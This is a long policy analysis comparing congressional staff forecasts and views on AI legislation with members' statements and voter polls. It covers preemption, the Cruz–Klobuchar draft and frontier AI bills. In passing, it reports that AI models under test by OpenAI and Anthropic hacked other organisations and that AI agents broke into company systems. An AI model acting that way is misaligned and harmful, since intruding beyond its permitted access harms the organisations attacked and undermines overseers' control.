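In April, the staffers' forecast for an AI framework was 11 percent, almost the same as the lobbyists' March figure for AI standards. The White House published its framework on the last day of the lobbyists' survey. If its publication had made people in Washington think a law was close, the April figure should have been noticeably higher, although the two groups' expectations might have differed to begin with.

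Party alone evidently does not explain why Republican staffers were so hopeful about a Republican Congress, because lobbyists' expectations differed little by party. On subjects other than AI, Republican lobbyists were more optimistic than Democratic lobbyists by an average of only 4 points in the earlier survey and 7 in March. On energy permitting, 57 percent of lobbyists in each party expected a law, while Republican and Democratic congressional staffers were 39 points apart.

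That fits the idea that control of Congress matters mainly to those who work in it. But clients pay lobbyists for realistic advice, and lobbyists talk to offices in both parties, so they may be better than staffers at keeping their hopes out of their forecasts.

### How the forecasts for 2023 to 2025 turned out

Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023 or 2024, so the large majority of staffers who had doubted it were right. After the 2024 election, with 24 legislative days left in the year, Axios (2024) described bipartisan ambitions to regulate AI as "all but dead".

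The staffers deserve only modest credit for this, because most bills fail and anyone who predicts that Congress will do nothing about a new subject will usually be right. Predicting which bills will pass is harder, and senior staffers could be too optimistic about deadlines even for routine legislation. In the 2023 round, 82 percent expected Congress to reauthorise the Federal Aviation Administration that year, and 61 percent expected a farm bill. Congress did not finish the aviation bill until May 2024, and by the end of 2023 it had only extended the old farm bill.

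The clearest AI-related success of the period was the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. No published Canvass forecast covers AI legislation in 2025, so the act cannot be used to judge the accuracy of staffers' predictions.

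It does show that some of the forecasts would be hard to score. If Congress had passed the act in 2024, a staffer who had answered "likely" to "AI regulation" could have claimed to be right, while one who had answered "unlikely" could have objected that the law was about sexual images and did not regulate AI developers. LSG would need to define what counts as passing AI regulation, for example by naming a bill or describing what it must do.

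Preemption is easier to define, but the timing of the question makes the answers harder to interpret. LSG asked four months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, was still pending when the survey closed on 26 November and failed in early December.

Neither failure shows whether a forecast about 2026 is right. The defence bill may even have lowered the figure, because staffers who expected preemption to become law in December 2025 had a reason to call new legislation in 2026 unlikely. Respondents might also have answered differently a few weeks later, once they knew that Republican leaders had failed twice in a year.

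### The preemption forecast in 2026

The White House tried again in 2026, and in June it was negotiating a package that would override state AI laws in exchange for measures to protect children and combat deepfakes, according to Axios (2026). *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news story on the website of Senator Warren, a critic of the industry, described the chances of passing any AI bill that year as narrowing by the day.

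Congress had passed no preemption law by early December, so the 70 percent of staffers who thought one unlikely to pass by the end of the year appear to be right. Republican staffers were less accurate than Democrats, with 38 percent calling passage likely, but most Republicans also doubted it.

Staffers can largely agree on a forecast and still be wrong. In the same November 2025 survey, 76 percent expected Democrats to win the House in 2026 and 90 percent expected Republicans to keep the Senate, according to Punchbowl News. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, so the staffers were wrong on the forecast they agreed on most. People who read the same newsletters and talk to the same colleagues can all make the same mistake, and the near-consensus that Congress would not pass an AI law could have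 been wrong for the same reason.

### The Senate bill and the end of the 119th Congress

The forecast about a federal AI framework runs until 3 January 2027. In the autumn of 2026, the most likely route to a framework was a safety bill that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

The draft combined the two subjects that LSG had asked about separately. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), it would have placed a duty of care on AI developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also have blocked unsafe models. Alongside these rules, and perhaps in return for them, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block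 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Expectations for the bill fell within a week. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that negotiators disagreed over how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

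Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. By late September the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

On 29 September both senators confirmed that the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. In October the committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

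The Cruz and Klobuchar bill had apparently still not been introduced in early December. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, and theirs was not among them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.
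- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, would have independent organisations evaluate models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Trahan wrote the first version of FRONTIER with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. She was still talking to him in December, but he had not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the only bipartisan bill at the time, with one Republican supporter.

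None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, a marked change from the White House framework and the Senate draft, which both included preemption. A staffer who answered "unlikely" in April because Democrats would never accept preemption might have been less sure about a bill without it, although Republicans and the companies lobbying them have less reason to support such a bill.

In April, 5 percent of Democratic staffers and 18 percent of Republican staffers expected Congress to pass a framework by 3 January. A law by then looks very unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they have little reason to compromise in December. Axios made the same observation about Republicans in November 2024, when they had just won the Senate and saw no strong incentive to make deals.

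The prospects for 2027 are less clear. AsiaOne reports that Democrats plan bills on independent testing, liability and electricity costs, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could also put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, particularly if an AI crisis builds support for it.

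The change of control would also let LSG test why Republican staffers expected Congress to pass preemption in 2025. If LSG repeated the question in 2027 and the party gap had disappeared, Republican control of Congress in 2025 would be the better explanation. If Republicans still expected preemption far more often than Democrats did, despite being in the minority, wishful thinking would be more likely.

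## What members themselves think, and how staff answers compare

No pollster seems to have published a survey on AI that went to every member of Congress. Most evidence about members' views comes from reporters who interviewed them or wrote to their offices, and from people who collected and sorted members' public statements. Members usually spoke under their own names, while the aides in the staff polls answered anonymously, so the two groups are hard to compare.

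### Asking members directly

Answering is politically risky for members, and there are so few of them that anonymity is hard to guarantee. Splitting the results for senators by party, committee and region would soon identify individuals.

Some members hold views on AI that they don't want attributed to them. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. The senior Democrat on one committee thought Coxon was wrong, but would say so only anonymously.

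The magazine National Journal has polled members on other subjects, but no AI question from its polls has turned up. The closest thing to a direct poll is the Congressional Progressive Caucus's November 2025 survey, which asked its members about adding preemption to the defence bill. The caucus reported a supermajority but published no counts. It ran the survey to settle its official position, so the survey was closer to an internal vote than an opinion poll. A member could also have opposed preemption in the defence bill but accepted it in a separate bill.

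Reporters have gotten more answers from members, but usually only a few at a time. In the spring of 2023, Fox News reporters asked members to grade their own understanding of AI from one to ten for *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. The five grades in the story ranged from 1.5 for Senator Cynthia Lummis to "eight or nine" for Representative Nancy Mace. Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, gave himself a five, so the grades probably measure confidence as much as knowledge.

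FedScoop's *Congressional offices experimenting with generative AI, though widespread adoption appears limited* describes an early inquiry to every member of the House and Senate AI caucuses, groups for members interested in AI. More than a dozen offices said whether they used generative AI.

In April 2026, Bobic and Larreal found over a dozen Democratic senators who were experimenting with chatbots. In September, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had never or rarely used AI. These findings are compatible, since Congress has 535 members. Neither team published how many people it asked, so neither result gives the share of members who use AI.

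| Who asked | When | Subject | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Spring 2023 | Own knowledge of AI | 5 members with published grades |
| FedScoop | Undated | AI use in the office | More than a dozen offices |
| Congressional Progressive Caucus | November 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | Not published |
| Bobic and Larreal | April 2026 | Own use of AI | Over a dozen Democratic senators who use it |
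| NOTUS | About May 2026 | Whether a label fitted the member | 10 interviews, 38 statements |
| Otterbein and colleagues | September 2026 | Own use of AI | More than two dozen members and governors who rarely or never use it |

### The NOTUS database

Anusha Mathur, the journalist who built the NOTUS database, looked for public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible. She could classify 256, a little under half of Congress. The published breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255, so one of the counts must be slightly off.

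Mathur sorted members into three groups: "critical", "positive" and "mixed". Members who had made sceptical statements or sponsored a bill for more AI safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act to preserve state AI rules, were likely to be classed as "critical". Those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI were likely to be classed as "positive". Senator Mike Lee, for example, had written in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure. Members "truly in the center" were classed as "mixed".

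Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were classed as positive and less than 15 percent as critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical, less than 15 percent were positive, and the rest, more than a quarter, were mixed.

These rules combine a member's view of AI with the member's view of regulating it. Senator Chris Murphy uses Claude to find the right phrase and also wants strict rules to protect children. He told Bobic and Larreal that he sees AI's benefit as much as he fears it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is even harder to classify. He and Lieu introduced a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, but after Coxon's warning he wrote that "we need AI to flourish", according to Solender. Under Mathur's rules, the bill is evidence for "critical" and the statement is evidence for "positive".

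The "critical" label can also cover Democrats who want very different laws. Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* describes one group, including Lori Trahan, that is looking for compromise and another that wants sweeping regulation.

Mathur called her method "inherently subjective", and she seems to have done the coding alone. The members she could not place may also be less divided than the others, because people with strong opinions on AI are more likely to have spoken about it publicly. The database dates from about early June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning, so some labels are probably out of date.

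### When the offices objected

Mathur emailed every member about the labels and got back 48 interviews and statements, equal to about 19 percent of the members she had categorized. Anxious Democratic communications aides also called, emailed and texted her to say that "critical" oversimplified their member's nuanced view. In response, she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed".

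The published percentages seem to come from the corrected database. If so, about 68 percent of Democrats were counted as critical before the complaints, which lowered that share by about 9 points. Democrats would originally have been about as uniformly critical as Republicans were positive.

Republican offices were much more comfortable with their labels. Only one asked for a change, from "mixed" to "positive". Only one Democrat in the "positive" group objected. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending was affecting members. That may explain the difference between the parties. For a Republican, the president and industry donors both favour a positive view of AI, whereas a Democrat's voters and unions are at odds with possible donors.

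The corrected labels may not be closer to what members think. Mathur first marked Representative Dave Min as critical because he told a roundtable in April that he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not deal with AI. When she wrote to him, he replied with a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned safety and jobs as challenges. These views are compatible, and his office had posted a news report containing the first remark on its website. It wasn't hiding his alarm, but it apparently didn't want his position summarized as "critical."

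A public position therefore depends partly on the occasion and on who writes the statement. Offices happy with their labels had little reason to reply, so the dozen changes don't mean a similar share of the other labels were wrong. But the labels of members who never answered depend entirely on Mathur's reading of what they had said or sponsored.

### Using AI to read members' statements

An independent study published on an online forum in January 2026 covered every member of Congress. Its author spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took human-level AI, how worried they were about AI as a danger to humanity, and how much they saw AI as a race with China. The author plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

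Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author judged that roughly 20 of the others took human-level AI seriously, with no obvious partisan split. The 21 members on the published list are ten Democrats, ten Republicans, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

The parties look less alike when the same 21 members are sorted by how the author described their concern about AI safety.

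| Concern about AI safety | Democrats | Republicans | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Concerned with a qualification ("somewhat", "mostly" or "maybe") | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not described as concerned | 1 | 6 | 0 |

All seven members in the bottom row were mainly worried about losing an AI race to China. In the larger group with usable quotes, the author thought scores for concern about human extinction looked mostly like noise, except that Democrats made up the majority of the most worried members. Moderates also appeared less worried than members at either end of the political spectrum, but the author did not put much weight on this.

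The author warned that the summaries were subjective and noisy and that politicians change their minds. Checks of many quotes found one minor mistake, and a sample of GPT-4o's scores looked reasonable. These checks are fairly good evidence that the members said what Claude reported, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the author published no comparison with independent human scores.

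Some of the 21 are on the list on weak evidence. Representative Dan Crenshaw's entry cites only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Representative Eric Burlison's entry quotes him saying that AI will probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people who don't expect AI to match humans also believe. The author concluded that there was no party split by looking at a plot, and a moderate difference between the parties could be invisible among so few high scorers.

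The study measured only what members had said in public. The 151 members without quotes may have thought a good deal about AI, so the number who privately took human-level AI seriously could be far higher than the study's count of about 20.

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, built on this study in November and got much larger numbers. Amram counted 42 senators (42 percent) and 120 House members (28 percent) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded every member first, then Amram checked the grades of nearly all senators and, less thoroughly, those of House members.

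The two counts don't establish a trend, because they measured different things. The January count covered statements about human-level AI, while Amram graded statements about catastrophe, used a different scale, and included newly elected people. Some of the increase is probably real, given the break-in at Hugging Face and the reaction to Coxon, but nobody can tell how much without applying one scale to both sets of statements. The gap between the chambers is also doubtful, because senators get more press attention and so have more statements on record.

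### Why the two studies differ on party

Mathur found a wide party divide and the January study found almost none, mainly because they measured different attitudes. In Mathur's database, a Republican who expects human-level AI and wants the United States to build it before China would probably be "positive", while a Democrat who expects and fears it would be "critical". Both would get a high score in the January study for taking human-level AI seriously.

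The January study's results on danger are closer to Mathur's. The most worried members are mostly Democrats, and worry is nearer to what she called "critical". The two measures still match only loosely, because her critical group could include members who cared about privacy or jobs and had never mentioned extinction.

Fear of catastrophe also seems to cross party lines more often than support for regulation does. According to the Office of Rep. Min, Republican Representative Eli Crane asked at the April roundtable whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Mathur's three groups do not include a separate one for members who share that fear but don't want new rules.

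The differences in timing and coverage probably matter less. Mathur finished about five months later, after the White House had sent Congress its framework, and she classified 256 members, while Claude had found quotes from about 384. Either difference could have changed the percentages somewhat, but would not easily turn an almost even split into such a wide one.

### AI use among members and aides

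Members seem to use AI less than their staff do. In the Capitol Pulse poll, 56 percent of aides used it at work at least sometimes. No comparable figure exists for members, but an anonymous Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that the number of senators who use it is "not very high". The Washington Post similarly described staffers as the real power users, based on its interviews.

Age is the obvious explanation, but individual examples can't show how strong its effect is, especially since reporters writing about an ageing Congress had a reason to quote its oldest members. The median senator is about 65, according to Bobic and Larreal, while the Institute for Family Studies gave an average age of 27 for congressional aides. The nine members whom Otterbein and colleagues interviewed and named as non-users or accidental users were between 68 and 88. But Senator John Hickenlooper,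 74, uses AI "for everything", and Representative Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day. House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

Members also need chatbots less because they have staff. Sydney Broome, the 22-year-old press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, told The Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours of work a week. When Fields had a town hall in a city she didn't know well, she asked Claude for a list of local television stations and reporters. Fields himself does not use AI.

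The answers also depend on what a pollster counts as using AI. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse didn't think he used AI, but he sees the AI summaries in Google searches. Senator Tim Kaine knew AI mainly from a tool that summarises his email chains, often incorrectly.

Whether members use AI is a poor guide to how they want it regulated. Representative Don Beyer, who took a master's degree in machine learning, sponsors a strict frontier AI bill. Representative Frank Pallone, who thinks he has never used AI, also wants to regulate it, and his spokesperson sent Otterbein and colleagues a statement comparing the case for regulating AI with the case for regulating heroin. Speaker Johnson doesn't use AI either, but he wants companies to regulate themselves.

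Not all members want their aides to become experts on AI. The committee Democrat who doubted Coxon told Solender that it would be "a waste" for staff to spend time learning about AI if a special committee could do that work. Representative Rosa DeLauro, by contrast, said she needed a "primer on AI". A poll of what staff know about AI would partly measure how much time their members let them spend learning about it.

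### Why aides agreed where members split

In CNCT's poll, 57 percent of aides in both parties wanted a mix of federal and state rules, while Mathur found members divided by party. Most of this difference is probably because CNCT asked which level of government should regulate AI, while Mathur recorded whether members were for or against AI and its regulation.

Aides and members look more alike when the questions are more similar. Aides split by party, with a 19-point gap, when asked to choose between government and private industry as the regulator. Senators of both parties voted together in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. That vote is closer to CNCT's question than anything in Mathur's database, though it doesn't show that the senators agree on what states should do.

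None of the Republican members Mathur interviewed told her that there should be no regulation at all. Representative Troy Downing said he wanted a "more permissive environment", which is compatible with some federal and some state rules, so one of his aides could have chosen that mix in CNCT's poll without disagreeing with him.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on an anonymous March 2026 survey of state legislators in the Ohio General Assembly, which received 40 replies. The percentages exactly match a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans.

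| Who should regulate AI | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73 | 28 |
| State government | 7 | 40 |
| Undecided | 20 | 24 |
| Nobody | 0 (calculated) | 8 |

The 45-point gap between the parties on federal regulation is well above its margin of error of about 28 points, so politicians can split by party even when they answer anonymously. The poll apparently had no option for shared regulation, so people who would have agreed on a mix may have had to choose opposing answers. That would support the explanation based on question wording.

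The Ohio parties also split the opposite way from the parties in Congress in the fight over preemption. Ohio's Republican legislators preferred state regulation, perhaps because they wanted to defend their own powers, or because they distrust federal rules in general.

Anonymity can still change what an individual says, as it did for the committee Democrat who doubted Coxon. If other Democrats privately share that doubt, their party is less worried than its public statements suggest. Republicans, conversely, could be more worried than they admit. So far reporters have published only the Democrat's anonymous comments, and even one such case from each party would not show how often members' private views differ from their public ones.

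There is little evidence on whether age or rank affects views on regulation. HillFaith's figures by age are unreliable, and we found no published breakdown by rank for the federal and state question. Younger aides may be less loyal to their party on a new subject than members who have spent decades in politics, but they may equally have chosen this work because they are partisan.

Members' need to take sides probably explains some of the difference. They have to decide whether to sign letters, sponsor bills and stand with party leaders, whereas an aide can pick the middle option in a survey and never be asked about it again. In August 2026, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Speaker Johnson to demand open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had hacked other organisations. All 19 signatories were Democrats. Some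 Republicans would surely have liked to question the companies too, but signing would have meant joining Democrats in accusing Congress, which their own party ran, of having "completely failed" on AI.

The president adds to this pressure. Democratic Representative Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", and Republican Representative Vince Fong called the president's leadership crucial. Aides work under the same president, but CNCT didn't ask them to support or oppose him. If it had offered "President Trump's approach" as an answer, Democratic and Republican aides would very likely have differed more in their responses.

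### Aides and their own members

No published poll matches aides' answers on any AI question with those of the member they work for, so even identical totals for aides and members would show very little about agreement within offices.

Matching totals for aides and members are not enough to establish how often aides agree with their own member. Suppose a pollster asked the member and one aide in each of 100 offices, and 57 members and 57 aides chose a mix of federal and state rules. Every aide might agree with their own member. But if the aides of the 43 members who rejected the mix all chose it, then the 43 aides who rejected it would all work for members who chose it, and aide and member would disagree in 86 offices. Real offices are surely much closer to the first case, because members hire people who broadly share their politics.

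Different totals are a little more informative. If 57 aides and only 30 members chose the mix, the aide and member would disagree in at least 27 offices. This minimum can't be worked out for the real polls, because CNCT and Mathur asked about different things and covered different offices.

Asking staffers what their member thinks doesn't fully solve the problem, because it has the weakness that Min's case illustrates. Even in an anonymous survey, a communications director may give the balanced version that the office prefers, out of habit. When LSG asked in 2023 whether AI risk legislation was important to the member, 55 percent of Republican staffers said it was, yet Mathur rated less than 15 percent of Republicans as critical of AI in 2026. The staffers may have described their members generously, members may have changed their minds in three years, or a member may want some legislation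 on risks and still like AI. The two results don't show which explanation is right.

A pollster could learn more by asking aides for both their own view and their member's, which would show how often aides believe they disagree with the member. To check whether they are right, the pollster would also need to know each aide's office and have the member's answer or a record of the member's statements. LSG presumably knows the offices of many people who sign up for The Canvass, but matching them to members could compromise the anonymity that makes them willing to answer.

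## How staff answers compare with voters' opinions

No pollster seems to have asked congressional staff and voters the same AI question, so any comparison has to pair questions that different organisations wrote for different purposes. The voter polls are much larger, with about 1,000 to 3,600 respondents each, and most include dates and results by party.

### Government or private industry

In CNCT's undated Capitol Pulse poll, 86 percent of aides said the government rather than private industry should regulate AI. The closest voter question comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants more public oversight of AI. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that 62 percent chose government, 24 percent chose companies and 14 percent were not sure.

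CNCT apparently offered aides no "not sure" option. Excluding unsure voters raises the share for government to 72 percent, still 14 points below the aides' figure. The two wordings are similar enough to conclude that clear majorities of both groups prefer the government, but not that aides prefer it more strongly, because safety standards are only one kind of regulation and the institute attached objections to most of its options.

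The institute publishes its full wording and tables, but it presents the results in a way that favours its cause. It headed one chart with the claim that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere in the same report, Republican support is 61 percent for government-led standards and 49 percent for coordinating standards with allies. The wording of the options also contributed to its most striking result, that voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option for no regulation left responsibility for illegal activity with users.

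Asking people to choose between government and industry also hides those who want both or neither. Balara (2026) reported in May that when Fox News asked registered voters about each separately, 51 percent assigned a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the federal government and 54 percent to the tech industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. Some of the 86 percent of aides might also have preferred such experts if CNCT had offered that option.

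### Whether states should keep a role

On state laws, 57 percent of aides chose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation, 37 percent federal regulation only and 3 percent state regulation only. CNCT probably asked this in the winter of 2025–26. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked voters which of three arrangements came closest to their view:

- Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation.
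- Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules, whatever Congress does.
- Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. The remaining 14 percent were unsure.

The institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70 percent of voters want states to keep some authority. That would make voters slightly more supportive of state authority than aides, 60 percent of whom chose the combination or state rules only. But voters in the first group may want states to stop regulating once Congress has acted, and aides who chose "federal regulation only" could want the same. If so, only 20 percent of voters clearly support a lasting role for the states, a far smaller share than among aides. The questions are worded too differently to show which group is more supportive of state laws.

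Polls on the 2025 moratorium are even less comparable with the staff answers, because an aide could want only federal rules and still oppose a ban on state rules that didn't replace them with federal ones. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters on 20–22 May 2025. According to Mahoning Matters, 59 percent opposed the moratorium and 25 percent supported it. Among Republicans, 50 percent opposed it and 31 percent supported it.

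In the same poll, reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 68 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology because doing so could roll back protections for children. Including that reason in the question may have affected how many agreed. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, was leading a coalition against the moratorium at the time. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* also reports opposition in both parties, from a poll taken while senators were still revising the bill.

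### How important it is to reduce the risks

In September 2023, LSG asked senior staffers how important it was to their member that Congress prioritise legislation to mitigate AI's potential risks, and 63 percent said it was important. No voter question matches this one well. The closest is again from the Fox News poll of May 2026. Balara reports that 40 percent of voters in that poll thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent thought it very urgent.

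The voters' total of 77 percent is higher, even though "very urgent" seems a stricter test than "important". But the polls are almost three years apart, and the staffers LSG surveyed were describing someone else's priorities. The voters' total might have been much lower in 2023, before AI agents had broken into any company's systems.

A later poll had a better sample but a less similar question. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That figure shouldn't be compared with LSG's 63 percent, because LSG asked about the priority of legislation, and few people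 would call human control unimportant.

### Whether the government is doing too little

Pollsters have asked voters whether they want more AI regulation than there is now, but none seems to have asked congressional staff specifically. The newest independent national poll is from the University of Southern California (USC), which surveyed 2,980 Americans in October 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 73 percent among people who use AI every day, so aides' familiarity with chatbots would be a weak reason to expect them to disagree.

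Other autumn polls found smaller majorities. Navigator Research found that 66 percent favoured more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported that nearly two-thirds favoured government regulation. Rasmussen is popular with conservatives, so a pollster's politics does not seem to change the answer much. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October found that 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters favoured stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In the same poll, 54 percent of voters said Congress was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

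Penta's ranking of the areas most in need of regulation can't be compared with these polls, because its respondents could want more regulation of AI without putting AI in their top three.

### Voters who hear both sides first

People often agree with a proposal in a poll because they haven't heard the objections to it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to correct for this by giving respondents a short briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before they decide. Experts from each side review the material. The program surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels that people choose to join, between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

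One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, hiring or medical coverage, to pass tests by the government or a government-verified third party before being used. The questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) alternates five arguments for the proposal with five against.

Most respondents found both objections convincing. Sixty-four percent, including 69 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats, were convinced that the private sector can deal with risks faster than the government, and 69 percent that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. But between 77 and 84 percent found each argument in favour convincing, and 79 percent favoured the proposal in the end.

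Some of that support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70 percent rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 percent of respondents must have favoured it while finding it no better than tolerable.

This result is a useful check on the other voter polls because it shows that support for AI rules can persist after voters hear the usual objections, which aides often hear from lobbyists. But no published staff poll includes a question about testing AI before release, so the 79 percent can't be compared with staff opinion. And the proposal covers ordinary decision-making software, not frontier AI specifically.

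The programme had asked about the same proposal in a survey of 3,610 registered voters on 16–23 February 2024, according to The Fulcrum. Support was 81 percent then, and the University of Maryland describes it as barely changed in 2025. LSG surveyed senior staffers during the same weeks in 2024, and few expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, whatever their own views on it.

The programme's 2026 surveys in politically competitive areas are less useful for judging how far the parties agree. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the questions had already attracted support from both parties in earlier surveys. Finding agreement again shows that it lasted, but not how often the parties agree in general.

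### Party gaps among staff and voters

| Question | Who answered | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, not industry, should regulate AI | Aides, Capitol Pulse | 96 | 77 | 19 |
| Government-led, not company-led, standards | Voters, AI Policy Institute | 67 | 61 | 6 |
| A mix of federal and state rules | Aides, Capitol Pulse | 57 | 57.5 | 0.5 (Republicans higher) |
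| States may regulate, at least until Congress acts | Voters, AI Policy Institute | 73 | 67 | 6 |
| AI risk laws are important to the member | Senior staffers, The Canvass | 71 | 55 | 16 |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | Voters, AI Policy Institute | 87 | 82 | 5 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Adults, USC | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Stricter regulation of AI | Voters, Reuters/Ipsos | 80 | 61 | 19 |
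| More regulation of AI | Adults, Navigator Research | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Government tests before AI programs go into use | Adults, University of Maryland | 81 | 84 | 3 (Republicans higher) |

On the choice between government and industry, where the staff and voter questions match best, the gap between the parties is about three times as large among aides as among voters. Most of the difference seems to come from Democratic aides. If 14 percent of voters in each party were unsure, then among those with an opinion, about 78 percent of Democratic voters and 71 percent of Republican voters chose government. On that assumption, the share choosing government is 18 points higher among Democratic aides than among their party's voters, but only 6 points higher among Republican aides than among theirs.

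It is uncertain whether aides are more divided by party than voters on this question. The voters' 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, allowing for the institute's weighting and assuming similar numbers of respondents from each party. CNCT would have needed to survey roughly 115 aides from each party for the difference between the two gaps to be statistically significant, and it may not have surveyed that many.

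The gap between the parties also varies across the voter polls. It is 13 to 19 points when the question is simply whether there should be more regulation, but it shrinks or reverses when the question is about a particular danger or rule. Surveys of local officials found the opposite pattern, in which party differences appeared on specific policies. Perhaps voters who dislike "regulation" in general will support a test or an off switch once somebody describes it, while officials think more about who would run it.

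CNCT's question about government and industry was general, and its 19-point gap is close to the voters' gaps on other general questions. So aides may be no more partisan about AI than voters are. The USC question may exaggerate the voters' gap, though. USC asked in October 2026 whether a government led by a Republican president was doing too little, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise him.

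In April 2025, before the Senate vote on the moratorium, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 58 percent of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, which reports the poll, discusses the Senate vote at length, but its results include no question on the moratorium.

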